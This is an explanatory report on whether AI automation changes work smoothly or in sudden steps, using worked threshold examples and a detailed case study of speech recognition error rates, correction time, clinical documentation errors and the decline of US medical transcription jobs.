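# Whether AI automation advances smoothly or in jumps: transcription and other cases

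## Four things that can change smoothly or in steps

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do, from farm machinery and telephone exchanges to the language models that now draft text and write software. People who study it disagree about whether machines take over a kind of work gradually or in sudden steps. The difference matters because gradual change gives workers and governments more time to adjust.

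Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues in an essay on horses and chess that machines improve steadily for decades but match the worker suddenly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group, seems to find the opposite. It reports that language models are improving across a broad range of office tasks at once (a "rising tide"), with little sign of abrupt gains on narrow sets of tasks ("crashing waves"). In an online discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI researcher Richard Ngo also argued for gradual change (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). He said that people do whatever machines cannot yet do, so machines take over the work piece by piece, with no abrupt handover.

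These positions conflict less than they appear to. The MIT group measured the quality of what machines produce, Ngo discussed machines' effect on the world, and Jones is interested in when a person stops being worth hiring. Any of these can change smoothly while another jumps.

### The four measures

This report distinguishes four quantities. *Capability* is how well a system performs a task under stated conditions, measured, for example, by its error rate or the share of tasks it completes acceptably. *Supervision* is the human time spent checking, correcting or assisting the system per unit of output. *Adoption* is the share of firms, workers or output that uses the technology. *Employment* is the number of people who do the job.

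An invented example shows how one of these can change smoothly while another jumps. A company receives invoices, and a clerk needs two minutes to type each one into the accounts, or 200 minutes per hundred. The company then buys software that reads invoices. The software gets 80% of them right in its first year, and its capability then rises steadily, by one percentage point a year, until it reaches 99%.

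The clerk now spends half a minute checking each invoice and five minutes fixing each wrong one. The *checking time* is 50 minutes per hundred invoices, even when none are wrong. The *correcting time* starts at 100 minutes and shrinks as errors become rarer. Supervision time therefore falls in another straight line, by five minutes a year, from 150 minutes at 80% accuracy to 60 minutes at 98%.

At some point the company will consider whether to stop checking. Suppose an error that slips through takes thirty minutes of phone calls to fix. At 97% accuracy, the three errors in every hundred invoices would take 90 minutes to fix if unchecked, while checking everything takes 65, so the clerk keeps checking. At 98%, both approaches take 60 minutes. At 99%, skipping the check takes 30 minutes of human time per hundred invoices, compared with 55 for checking. The company drops the check when the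 software makes its usual one-point improvement that year, and human time halves after eighteen years of falling by five minutes at a time.

Employment can take yet another path, which cannot be inferred from accuracy figures alone. At 90% accuracy, each invoice needs half the human time it did before the software, but if the company is handling twice as many invoices, it needs as many clerk-hours as before. Or the company might keep all its clerks through years of lighter work, then close the department when invoices no longer need checking.

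### Thresholds and aggregation

A *threshold* is the level of quality or cost at which a user switches from one way of working to another. A single firm's decision to buy is nearly always a step, because the firm either signs the contract or does not. Whether an industry moves in a step depends on how its members' thresholds are distributed.

Firms considering the same invoice software may require different minimum accuracies, because some can tolerate more mistakes than others. In one hypothetical industry of 100 firms, the minimums are spread evenly from 80% to 99%, with five firms at each whole percentage. In another industry of 100 firms, 90 require 95%, five accept 80% and five require 99%.

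| Year | Accuracy | Firms using the software, minimums spread evenly | Firms using the software, most insisting on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 85% | 30 | 5 |
| 10 | 90% | 55 | 5 |
| 14 | 94% | 75 | 5 |
| 15 | 95% | 80 | 95 |
| 19 | 99% | 100 | 100 |

The software is identical in both columns. In the evenly spread industry, adoption rises by five firms a year. In the bunched industry, no firms adopt for fourteen years and then nearly all do at once, so someone who tracked only adoption might well conclude that the technology had made a breakthrough.

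Adding industries together can also hide steps. If one industry bunches at 85%, another at 88% and a dozen more at other levels, each jumps, but the total for the economy rises fairly evenly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *misconceptions about continuous takeoff* made the same point about technical progress, observing that many separate S-curves look like a smooth slope from a distance when no single event is big enough to dominate. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) applies this reasoning to the work of improving AI itself, arguing that where the tasks are varied, machines take them over a few at a time and the transition is less sudden.

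Economists have long used differences among adopters to explain how technologies spread. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits the idea to a 1969 paper by Paul David that remained unpublished for many years. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, explains that users expect different benefits from a new technology, with most near the average and a few far above or below it. The price falls over time, and each user buys when the benefit exceeds the cost. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, faster as the price falls through the range where most users' benefits lie, and slow again as the last users adopt. The more tightly the benefits cluster, the steeper the middle of the curve, and the table's last column shows the extreme case.

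An S-curve does not prove that this is what happened, though. Hall explains that a model in which all users are alike and the price never changes produces the same shape if people learn about the technology from their neighbours. Hall also gives reasons why adoption may come long after a machine is good enough. A firm pays much of the cost of switching upfront and can't recover it, so it has reason to wait if it is unsure of the benefit. The purchase price may also be the smaller part of the cost. Hall cites an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that the full cost of adopting networked computer systems was about ten times the cost of the hardware. And when a technology is worth more to each user as more people have it, every new user gives others more reason to adopt it, so slow adoption can speed up sharply.

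A measure of capability can also contain a threshold. Mertens and colleagues note that some apparent leaps in AI ability may come partly from the way researchers score the tests. For example, if each invoice has ten fields, software might improve its chance of reading each field correctly by one point a year, from 80% to 99%. If errors in different fields are independent and an invoice counts as correct only when all ten fields are right, the share of correct invoices rises from about 11% to about 90%. That share grows by little more than one point in the first year and almost nine in the last, so steady progress in reading fields looks like a sudden improvement towards the end.

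### When people fill the gaps

Yudkowsky suggested to Ngo that complicated systems usually have thresholds as well as smooth parts. In his view, people picture the future of AI as a single smooth curve only because they don't yet know its details. Human history had a sharp threshold somewhere around language or culture, and Yudkowsky took this as a reason to expect some odd thresholds in the history of AI too.

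Ngo answered with the argument about gaps. Suppose a job has ten equal parts and machines learn one more of them each year. People do the other nine in the first year and eight in the second, so output never has to wait for a machine that can do everything. Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed human culture, an awkward case for this argument. Ngo's explanation was that humans had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, and he thought they would have developed more gradually if they had. He claimed only that there should not be "too many" thresholds in the impact of AI.

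Yudkowsky accepted part of this but drew a different conclusion. He expected early AI to produce industries where people still do most of the work and a machine does one thing, with little effect on GDP, until AI became powerful enough to bypass the human economy. Both he and Ngo thought people would do what machines couldn't for a while, but they disagreed about what happens once machines can do everything. In the ten-part job, the last part is no bigger than the others, but once a machine can do it, the process no longer needs a person. Ngo's argument is strongest while people remain better or cheaper at something in the workflow. It applies much less to the end of that period, which is the part Jones cares about.

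The argument also assumes that a person can fill a gap with little extra work, and recent economics research casts some doubt on that. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. For example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. An AI system might do the three middle steps in one go, with the data scientist checking only the finished report. Adding a step to this chain requires no more checking and only lowers the chance that the result is right. Giving a middle step back to a person breaks the chain, so somebody has to check or do work by hand at one more point. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better in isolation.

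An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a jump. Two neighbouring steps take a person 20 minutes each. Checking a finished result takes 10 minutes, whether the AI did one step or both, and after a failure the AI tries again and the person checks again. While the AI's chance of getting a step right is below 50%, doing both steps by hand takes the least human time, at 40 minutes. Above 50%, giving the AI both steps takes the least. Handing over just one step is never the fastest option, so the half-automated stage that Ngo's argument leads one to expect does not occur. Although the division of labour changes abruptly at 50%, the human time falls gradually from 40 minutes at that point to about 12 minutes when the AI gets each step right 90% of the time.

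Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of this in data on which job tasks people already give to AI. They found that these tasks are next to each other in the workflow more often than chance would produce, which supports the idea that neighbouring steps matter. However, the data only show where people use AI and do not show any firm switching suddenly.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar result from the way workers divide their time. In their model, the quality of a product depends on the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which changes the payoff to automating the next one. Firms may then have to automate several tasks together or none, even while the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise in the meantime because the tasks that still need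 a person become more valuable. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, distinguishes the gradual shifts in the content of existing jobs that come from smooth technical change from the abrupt reorganisations that come when the number of distinct jobs changes or when interfaces between tasks become standard. All three papers establish that steady progress *can* produce steps, but we need the historical cases to judge how often it does.

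### Smoothness, speed and the scale of the chart

People often hear "smooth" as "slow". This confusion has long been present in discussions of AI "takeoff", the passage from the first very useful AI systems to ones far beyond human ability. Raemon (2024), in *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, complained that writers had for years called a continuous takeoff "slow" when it might well take less calendar time than a discontinuous one. If AI helps improve AI throughout, the gains start to compound early. A commenter on the post added that the date of takeoff is a separate matter, since someone in 2000 could have predicted a takeoff that was smooth, short and still decades away.

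In the invoice example, if the software's accuracy rose by five points a year instead of one, adoption would still climb smoothly in the industry with evenly spread thresholds, but it would finish in about four years. The industry with bunched thresholds and the slower software does not jump until year fifteen. A clerk would therefore have far more warning before the sudden change than before the smooth one, provided somebody knew where the threshold lay. Mertens and colleagues similarly note that the smooth progress they found can still affect the labour market a lot if it is fast.

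One way to measure how suddenly something changes is to time the middle of the change. Forethought does this for AI research, measuring from when an extra 1% of AI labour adds a tenth as much to progress as an extra 1% of human labour to when it adds nine tenths as much. It acknowledges that these cut-offs are arbitrary, and it treats this duration separately from how much faster research then goes. The same measure works for adoption. Going from 10 firms to 90 takes sixteen years in the evenly spread industry and less than a year in the bunched one.

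Whether sixteen years counts as gradual depends on how many years the chart covers. Hall describes the spread of electric motors in American factories, where they supplied about 4% of manufacturing horsepower in 1898 and nearly all of it by about 1940. That change took most of a working life. The clothes washer took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of American homes to three quarters, and the video recorder took less than ten. The video recorder's spread looks like a long ramp on a chart of a single decade, but like a step on a chart of a century, where it takes up less than a tenth of the width.

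A wide view can also hide a step. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reproduces a graph of British GDP on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to find, because the line is one smooth exponential. GDP adds together every trade in the country, so some trades may have changed abruptly even though the total grew smoothly. The interval between measurements also affects whether a change looks smooth or sudden. Yearly figures for the bunched industry would show 90 firms buying the software all at once, while monthly figures might show seven or eight buying it each month.

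## Transcription: how much correction speech recognition needs

In the invoice example, better software reduced the time the clerk spent correcting mistakes but not the time spent looking for them. Speech recognition divides human work in much the same way. Researchers have scored speech recognition systems by the same method for decades, and several have timed people correcting their draft transcripts.

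### Word error rate

The standard score is *word error rate* (WER). A scorer lines up the machine's transcript with a careful human one and counts the words that the machine replaced with others (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions). The total, divided by the number of words spoken, is the WER:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a doctor dictates "the patient should not stop taking the tablets" and the software writes "the patient should stop taking the tablet". It has dropped one word and changed another, which makes two errors in eight words, a word error rate (WER) of 25%. Both errors count the same, although one reverses the doctor's instruction and the other hardly matters. Sellers often quote accuracy instead, which is roughly 100% minus the WER.

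### Error rates from the 1990s to 2026

Early dictation programs such as DragonDictate worked only if the speaker paused between words. *A Method for Form Completion Using Speech Recognition and Text Comparison* (2004), a patent application, dates the first commercial system for continuous speech to 1994. *Continuous speech transcription* (1997) reports that a reseller of IBM's medical dictation software quoted an accuracy of 97% to 99%, and adds that somebody still had to edit the text.

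Independent tests from the following years found more errors. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (Johnson, Lapkin and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2000 test in which 12 physicians tried three dictation packages. The best got about 7% to 9% of words wrong, and the other two about 13% to 15%. A 2001 test of IBM's radiology software found an error rate of about 10%. Dictation is also fairly easy to transcribe, because one person speaks into a microphone and wants the software to get the words right.

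Conversation is harder, and for years it was the main benchmark for research systems. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had reached "human parity" on recorded telephone calls. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) rescored the same machine and human transcripts in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*. On calls between strangers, the machine's WER was 6.9% and the human transcribers' was 7.0%. On calls between friends and relatives, who speak more informally, the figures were 12.9% and 14.0%.

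So the claim held up on those recordings, but human accuracy depends on how carefully people transcribe. Mansfield and colleagues cite a study of other telephone calls in which people made errors in 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they transcribed carefully and 9.6% when they worked quickly. They also note that the benchmark calls have little noise and do not represent the current US population. In a separate study they cite, several leading systems had an average WER more than 80% higher for Black speakers than for white speakers. Buyers could therefore infer little from parity on one set of calls about how well the software would transcribe their own recordings.

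The same problem affects current scores. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that covered 86 systems by March 2026. The best average WER was 5.42% on short English clips, mostly under 30 seconds, and 7.32% on longer recordings. These averages hide large differences between kinds of audio. The company Cohere (2026) reports that its system, the leader on short clips, had a WER of 1.25% on clean audiobook recordings, 8.15% on meetings and 10.84% on earnings calls.

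Another ranking, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives lower figures. The Chinese company StepFun took first place in September 2026 with a WER of 1.7%, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). Much of the gap between the two rankings comes from differences in their tests. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, a widely used open model, has a WER of 7.44% in the ranking that Srivastav and colleagues describe but scored 4.2% on Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. The index includes cleaned-up versions of two public datasets, as Artificial Analysis's *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* shows.

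StepFun's progress looks like a jump, since its previous model had a WER of 4.7%, but the field's progress looks much smoother. The leading system already had a WER of 2.3% when Artificial Analysis launched version 2.0 of the index earlier in 2026. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, but a customer who always bought the best system would have seen a much smaller improvement than one who stayed with StepFun.

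Speech recognition still has trouble with difficult audio. A model Microsoft released on December 3, 2026 averages a word error rate (WER) of 4.5% across 64 languages on a test of people reading aloud. But Microsoft warns in its announcement, *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), that models which look nearly perfect on clean recordings can still struggle with noise and accents. Error rates can also vary between services on the same material. In an earlier comparison on psychiatric interviews, *Using HIPAA (Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act)–Compliant Transcription Services* found median WERs of about 7% to 9% for a human transcription service, about 9% for Amazon's software, 16% for Whisper and 19% for the software built into a video-call service.

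### The time it takes to correct a draft

The time a person spends turning a machine's draft into a finished transcript is

supervision = checking cost + errors × time per fix

An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words. This example assumes that a person checks the draft by listening to the whole recording once, which takes 60 minutes, and needs five seconds for each fix. The five-second figure is only a guess. The example also assumes that typing the hour from scratch takes 300 minutes, in line with Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016), who note in *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency* that manual transcription can take more than five times as long as the recording.

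| WER | Errors | Checking (minutes) | Correcting (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,600 | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| 32% | 2,880 | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 60 | 150 | 210 |
| 10% | 900 | 60 | 75 | 135 |
| 5% | 450 | 60 | 37.5 | 97.5 |
| 1% | 90 | 60 | 7.5 | 67.5 |

Each percentage point of WER adds 7.5 minutes of correction per hour of audio, so each successive halving of the error rate saves less time. Going from 20% to 10% saves 75 minutes per hour of audio, while going from 2% to 1% saves 7.5. StepFun's new model made almost two thirds fewer errors than its predecessor. With the checking and correction times assumed here, an editor would need 73 minutes per hour of audio instead of 95, about a quarter less. At a WER of 1%, checking takes up almost nine tenths of the editor's time.

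The way of working changes abruptly at two points on this otherwise smooth line. The first is at an error rate of 32%, where editing takes exactly as long as typing. If the software is worse than that, a sensible transcriber ignores it and spends 300 minutes typing, so improvement from 50% to 33% changes nothing about the work. Below 32%, the transcriber becomes an editor. Because the two methods take equally long at 32%, the hours don't jump there. They are flat until that point and then fall steadily. The second change comes when people stop checking the transcript, which depends on how much damage the missed errors would do.

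The break-even point also depends on how fast the transcriber types. A professional who can type an hour of speech in 180 minutes breaks even at 16%, so bad drafts are more likely to slow down a fast typist than a slow one.

### When editing beats typing

Gaur and colleagues looked for this break-even point by experiment. The larger of their two studies, which Gaur (2015) had described in an earlier paper of the same title, used 16 one-minute clips from TED talks and 160 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group of 16 typed the clips from scratch. Nine other groups of the same size edited machine drafts, each group at a different WER from 15% to 55%. The researchers made the software search less thoroughly for the right words, rather than inserting mistakes by hand, so the drafts contained real recognition errors. A transcript counted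 only if its final WER was below 10%.

In one study, editing a speech recognizer's draft was faster than typing from scratch only when the draft's word error rate was below about 30%. A second study, in which 16 people each worked on drafts of varying quality, found the same threshold.

The result is close to the calculated 32%, though that figure depends heavily on the guess about the time per fix. More surprisingly, people switched methods too late. The time per clip kept rising until the WER reached about 45%, then started to fall because many people gave up on the draft. When the WER was over 50%, 42.5% of workers deleted large parts of the text and retyped them, compared with 7.1% when it was under 30%. Between 30% and 45%, most kept editing even though the draft was slowing them down. In the second study, people who had seen good drafts were also less willing to abandon bad ones.

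These workers often misjudged whether a draft was helping them, which matters for how smoothly adoption advances. The firms in the first section, by contrast, switched as soon as the software met their requirements. In an office, the manager usually decides whether staff edit drafts or type from scratch, and could also overestimate or underestimate how much the drafts help.

Crowdworkers on one-minute clips may not behave like professionals, and the software did worse in an earlier trial with hospital staff. Mohr, Turner and colleagues (2003), in *Speech Recognition as a Transcription Aid*, randomly assigned physicians' dictations either to ordinary typing or to speech recognition followed by editing. They also assigned the secretaries and transcriptionists at random, which makes it less likely that the better typists all ended up in one group. They measured how long staff worked for each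 minute of dictation.

In the endocrinology division, secretaries were 87.3% as productive with speech recognition as without it (confidence interval 83.3% to 92.3%), so the same dictation took them about 15% longer. According to Johnson and colleagues, the trial covered 2,354 reports. In psychiatry, transcriptionists were 63.3% as productive with the software and secretaries 55.8%, so the secretaries needed almost 80% more time. The review's introduction cites the trial as evidence of improved productivity, but Mohr and colleagues concluded the opposite.

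Dictation software of that period made errors in roughly 7% to 15% of words in other tests, well below Gaur's threshold. The drafts still slowed the hospital staff down, perhaps partly because these people typed for a living. If a secretary could type an hour of dictation in 180 minutes and the drafts had a WER of 10%, each fix would have to take about ten seconds instead of five to produce the endocrinology result. That seems plausible for a clinical note, because a secretary also has to add headings, set out lists and tidy the doctor's grammar. WER doesn't measure this work, and a rough draft may make some of it harder.

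The time per fix also varies from one program to another. In the 2000 test with 12 physicians, completing a report took 14.7 minutes with the package that had the lowest error rate, but 12.2 minutes with a rival that made errors in about 14% of words. A program with more errors can save time if the errors are easy to spot and fix.

Hospitals had reason to buy the software even if it did not save labour, because it could shorten the wait for reports. Reports typed by a secretary wait in a queue, sometimes for days. At one US military medical facility in Johnson and colleagues' review, speech recognition reduced the average wait for a radiology report from 15.7 hours to 4.7, and at another from 89 hours to 19. In a small emergency-department study, the wait fell from about 40 minutes to under four, while errors per chart rose from 1.2 to 2.5. A doctor with a patient waiting might accept the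 extra errors to get the report sooner. A hospital that cares about delay may adopt the software years before one that cares only about typing costs.

Live captions have a different threshold because a corrector cannot fall behind the speaker. At five seconds per fix, one person who could listen and correct at the same time would manage 720 fixes an hour, which is 8% of 9,000 words. Above that error rate, some mistakes stay on the screen or a second person has to help. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tested this kind of arrangement by having 75 people, none of them professional captioners, correct machine captions as they appeared. The corrected captions were accurate enough for deaf and hard-of-hearing users to rate them positively for understandability. In separate focus groups, 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing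 people valued the human effort highly.

### When people stop checking

As with the invoices, whether to stop checking depends on how much harm an uncaught error does. Most transcript errors are harmless because the reader can see what the speaker meant, but a few are very harmful.

Suppose each uncorrected error takes an average of 15 seconds of a reader's time, as it might in notes of an internal meeting. Checking the transcript then takes as much time as it saves at a WER of 4%. At that rate an hour of speech has 360 errors, and either an editor spends 90 minutes finding and fixing them or readers lose 90 minutes in total. If the average is ten minutes, as it might be for medical records, the break-even WER is about 0.07%, or six errors in an hour of speech.

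At this threshold the editor's work drops abruptly from 90 minutes to nothing. The total time people spend doesn't jump, because readers now spend time dealing with the errors instead, but it falls faster from then on because nobody has to listen to the recording. A single release can be enough to cross the threshold. A firm with StepFun's error rates on its own recordings would have had good reason to check meeting notes made with the old model, at 4.7%, and to stop checking them with the new one, at 1.7%.

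This step can be less abrupt if people check only part of the output. A hospital could stop checking most of each note but still have someone listen to the drug names and doses. A firm could check only the calls with poor sound. Both reduce the cost of checking, which is fixed in the formula, and spread the change over a longer period.

### Errors that reviewers miss

The calculation so far assumes that a person who checks a draft finds every mistake. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) measured how many mistakes checkers find. They studied 217 notes that 144 physicians at two US health care organisations dictated in 2016. Software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. For comparison, a medical or pharmacy student transcribed each recording, playing it repeatedly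 at different speeds. Two annotators marked the errors at each stage, and two physicians judged which of them could affect a patient's care.

| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 7.4 | 209 of 217 | 138 of 217 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 129 of 217 | 32 of 217 |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 92 of 217 | 17 of 217 |

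The transcriptionists removed about 94% of the errors. That brought the notes to roughly the level of typed ones, in which the same researchers had earlier found 0.45 errors per 100 words. The physicians' review had a much smaller effect, reducing the total from 461 errors to 328 and the clinically significant ones from 41 to 21.

The errors that remained after transcriptionists edited the machine drafts were also more likely to be clinically significant (8.9%, compared with 5.7% in the unedited drafts). One likely reason is that some serious errors still produce plausible sentences. The software wrote "adequate" where a doctor had said "inadequate", and in another note it inserted a "no" before a diagnosis. A reader who hasn't heard the recording has no reason to question such a sentence. All three versions of one note left out the instruction that the patient should take the painkiller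 oxycodone only as needed.

Physicians also left in errors that were easy to see. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that some doctors barely review their notes, or don't review them at all. The study's own annotators also missed errors. On a subset of notes, each overlooked about a fifth of those the other had found.

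The study covers one vendor's software in one year, so its 7.4% error rate is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Its findings about reviewers may be less dated. They matter even more where hospitals use "front-end" speech recognition, in which the doctor dictates straight into the record and corrects the text alone. This removes the transcriptionist's review, the stage that eliminated most of the errors. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study in which emergency doctors needed 18% more time for documentation with speech recognition than with a keyboard and mouse, and made 4.3 times as many errors. The hospital may save a transcriptionist's wages, but the job of correcting the text moves to a doctor, who earns more and has less time for it.

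Machine transcripts may also be hard to check because their wrong words tend to fit the context, so the text still reads smoothly. Mansfield and colleagues found that human transcribers mostly leave words out, especially fillers such as "um" and short signals that they are listening, while machines more often write a wrong word. On calls between friends and relatives, the machine was 80% more likely than people to get a content word wrong and about three times as likely to insert one that nobody had said. They also used a language model to estimate how predictable the words were. The machine's substitutions tended to be more predictable than the words actually spoken, and this tendency was stronger than in human errors. They caution that their language model resembled the one inside the recogniser, which may have exaggerated the difference.

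Newer systems can also write whole phrases that have no basis in the recording. Microsoft acknowledges that some models still do this. An invented sentence of ten words adds only 0.1 percentage points to the WER of an hour's recording, so a system can have an excellent score and still produce one. An editor who reads the transcript without listening to the recording may well miss it. Brown University's *Speech to text models*, a guide for users of its computing service, describes a partial remedy. The university uses a version of Whisper that finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and passes only those to the model. In its experience, this significantly reduces invented text.

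WER also doesn't measure everything a finished transcript needs. Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capital letters and filler words before scoring so that they can compare systems with different styles fairly, but an editor still has to correct the punctuation. A meeting transcript can have every word right and attribute half of them to the wrong speaker. Perfect software will also record a doctor's slip of the tongue. The magazine For The Record described a study in which 79 expert transcriptionists looked for mistakes in 2,391 dictations during a working day and found that doctors made significant errors when dictating. Some checking may therefore be worthwhile even at a WER of zero.

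### Notes drafted by AI scribes

Unlike dictation software, an AI scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a clinical note from it. WER cannot measure the quality of the note, because a summary has no single correct wording to compare it with. The scribe can transcribe every word correctly and still leave a symptom out of the note or wrongly add a finding. The doctor normally checks the draft against their memory of the visit, which is much quicker than listening to the recording again but less reliable.

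*Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, a study of long-term care in Germany, cites earlier work in which a digital scribe more than doubled the speed of documenting a patient's history and physical examination, compared with typing or ordinary dictation. It also describes a review of 29 articles, many of which found time savings and more complete records, while others found difficulties. It notes that most studies of speech recognition in medicine took place in controlled or experimental settings, so the savings in routine care may differ.

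These results measure speed and completeness, but the formula needs to know how much of a scribe's draft clinicians rewrite. Zhou's dictated notes are a rough comparison, because those physicians also received a draft from someone else. Even after a professional had corrected the text, they changed the style of 71 of the 217 notes, added information to 59 and deleted information from 37. In much of this editing, doctors were completing or reconsidering what they had said rather than fixing recognition errors, and they may do the same with a scribe's draft however good it becomes.

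A low rate of editing would also be hard to interpret. A doctor who signs a note unchanged may have read a good draft carefully or barely looked at it, and both would appear in the data as time saved. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare the signed notes with recordings of the visits, as Zhou and colleagues did for dictation.

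## Transcription jobs since speech recognition arrived

Better speech recognition reduces the time a transcript takes, but employment also depends on how much people dictate and who corrects the software's drafts. The best US record covers medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' dictation into written reports. They held close to 100,000 wage and salary jobs in 1999, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical transcriptionists* (2001). By May 2025 they held 41,550.

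### The employment figures

The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, starting with the *2001 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The last figure comes from Wagedex's *Medical Transcriptionist Salary* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's data. The survey leaves out self-employed transcriptionists.

| Survey | Jobs | Average change per year since the row above |
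|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 94,090 | |
| 2002 | 99,160 | +5,070 |
| May 2008 | 86,200 | −2,160 |
| May 2011 | 76,570 | −3,210 |
| May 2015 | 57,830 | −4,690 |
| May 2018 | 53,730 | −1,370 |
| May 2019 | 55,780 | +2,050 |
| May 2020 | 49,530 | −6,250 |
| May 2021 | 55,830 | +6,300 |
| May 2022 | 48,680 | −7,150 |
| May 2023 | 52,420 | +3,740 |
| May 2025 | 41,550 | −5,440 |

Employment fell by 58% between 2002 and 2025, or about 3.7% a year on average. The decline was gradual overall, though faster in some periods. The steepest sustained fall came between 2011 and 2015, when a quarter of the jobs disappeared.

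The swings after 2018 are probably mostly noise. The standard error of the May 2020 estimate was 4.8%, so the true number could easily have been a few thousand higher or lower. Median pay also dropped 15% in 2021 and recovered the next year. The survey may have reached a different mix of employers in 2021, which seems more likely than employers hiring 6,000 people and letting them go within a year.

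In the latest figures, the occupation lost about 5,400 jobs a year measured from 2023, but about 2,400 a year measured from 2022. It is still shrinking, but the data don't show whether the decline has recently sped up.

Changes in the official definition don't explain the steep fall after 2011. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008* still described people using "transcribing machines with headset and foot pedal". By the May 2011 edition, the description covered "various electronic devices", and the wording was the same in 2023. Wagedex warns that occupational definitions changed in 2018 and 2021, but this occupation's description did not.

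A separate household survey also found a steep fall. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 43,000 women working full time as medical transcriptionists in 2011 and 18,000 in 2017. The percentage fall is much larger than employers reported, but the series leaves out men and part-time workers. It also dropped by a third in a single year and then partly recovered, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

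### From typing to editing

Transcriptionists' work also changed gradually. Occupational Outlook Quarterly's *Medical transcriptionists* (2001) reported that speech recognition already allowed some transcriptionists to type less and edit more. The software was more common in radiology and pathology, where doctors use a more standard vocabulary. A later edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job handbook predicted that the software would spread to all specialties as it improved. The October 2026 edition of the Bureau's *Medical Transcriptionists* describes working from software drafts as most common and typing from a recording as less common.

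Editing usually pays less per line than typing. Cyndi Sandusky of the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), the transcriptionists' professional body, estimated that an edited line typically paid 50% to 60% as much as a typed one, though this varied by company (quoted in Chavis, 2020, *Documentation Integrity in the Age of Speech Recognition*). At those rates, an editor has to finish 1.7 to 2 times as many lines per hour as a typist to earn the same. The endocrinology secretaries in the 2003 hospital trial, who were 13% less productive with machine drafts, would have earned about half as much as they did by typing.

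Sandusky also put the industry standard for editors at about 150 to 200 lines an hour, with 65 characters to a line. At roughly 11 words per line, an hour of continuous speech would take four to five and a half hours to edit. The example in the previous section, based on a guess of five seconds per fix, implies less than two hours for a draft with a word error rate of 7.4%. That guess may be too low for medical work, because editors also verify patient details and flag contradictions for the doctor. Sandusky's figure may also be closer to a minimum quota than an average.

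Chavis cites a 2018 analysis by Dale Kivi, an industry specialist, which found that editors made $8 to $10 an hour and the most productive made $16. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey for May 2018, transcriptionists' median pay was $16.72 an hour, and only a tenth earned less than $10.50. Many editors work as independent contractors, whom the survey leaves out, so Kivi may have been describing a worse-paid group.

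Employees' pay has also fallen behind inflation. Wagedex calculates that their median real pay was 14.3% lower in 2025 than in 2015. It has risen since 2021, but some of the increase may come from the loss of low-paid jobs rather than from raises.

Some of the time saved came from lower standards rather than better software. Transcriptionists used to correct grammar and punctuation as they typed. Sandusky told Chavis that editors now leave run-on sentences, slang and abbreviations as the doctor dictated them and concentrate on medical accuracy. A hospital that accepts rougher prose needs less editing even if the software makes as many mistakes as before.

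### Correction by doctors

When hospitals adopt front-end speech recognition, doctors take over some of the work that transcriptionists used to do. Roop (2015), in *The Human Touch*, reports an informal comparison by Susan Dooley, then president of AHDI, that put the cost of a doctor's time at $70 an hour and a documentation specialist's at $16. At those rates, the hospital saves money only if the doctor corrects a note in less than a quarter of the time a specialist would take.

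A hospital may record a saving even when its doctors spend longer on documentation. Mark Friedberg, who led a RAND study of physician satisfaction, told AHDI members that hospitals eliminated transcription salaries but did not pay doctors more for reviewing documentation. Costs could therefore fall at first, but he said burnout and dissatisfaction among doctors soon cost more than the hospitals had saved. AHDI has an interest in this argument, and Roop gives no measurements of the time doctors spent on corrections.

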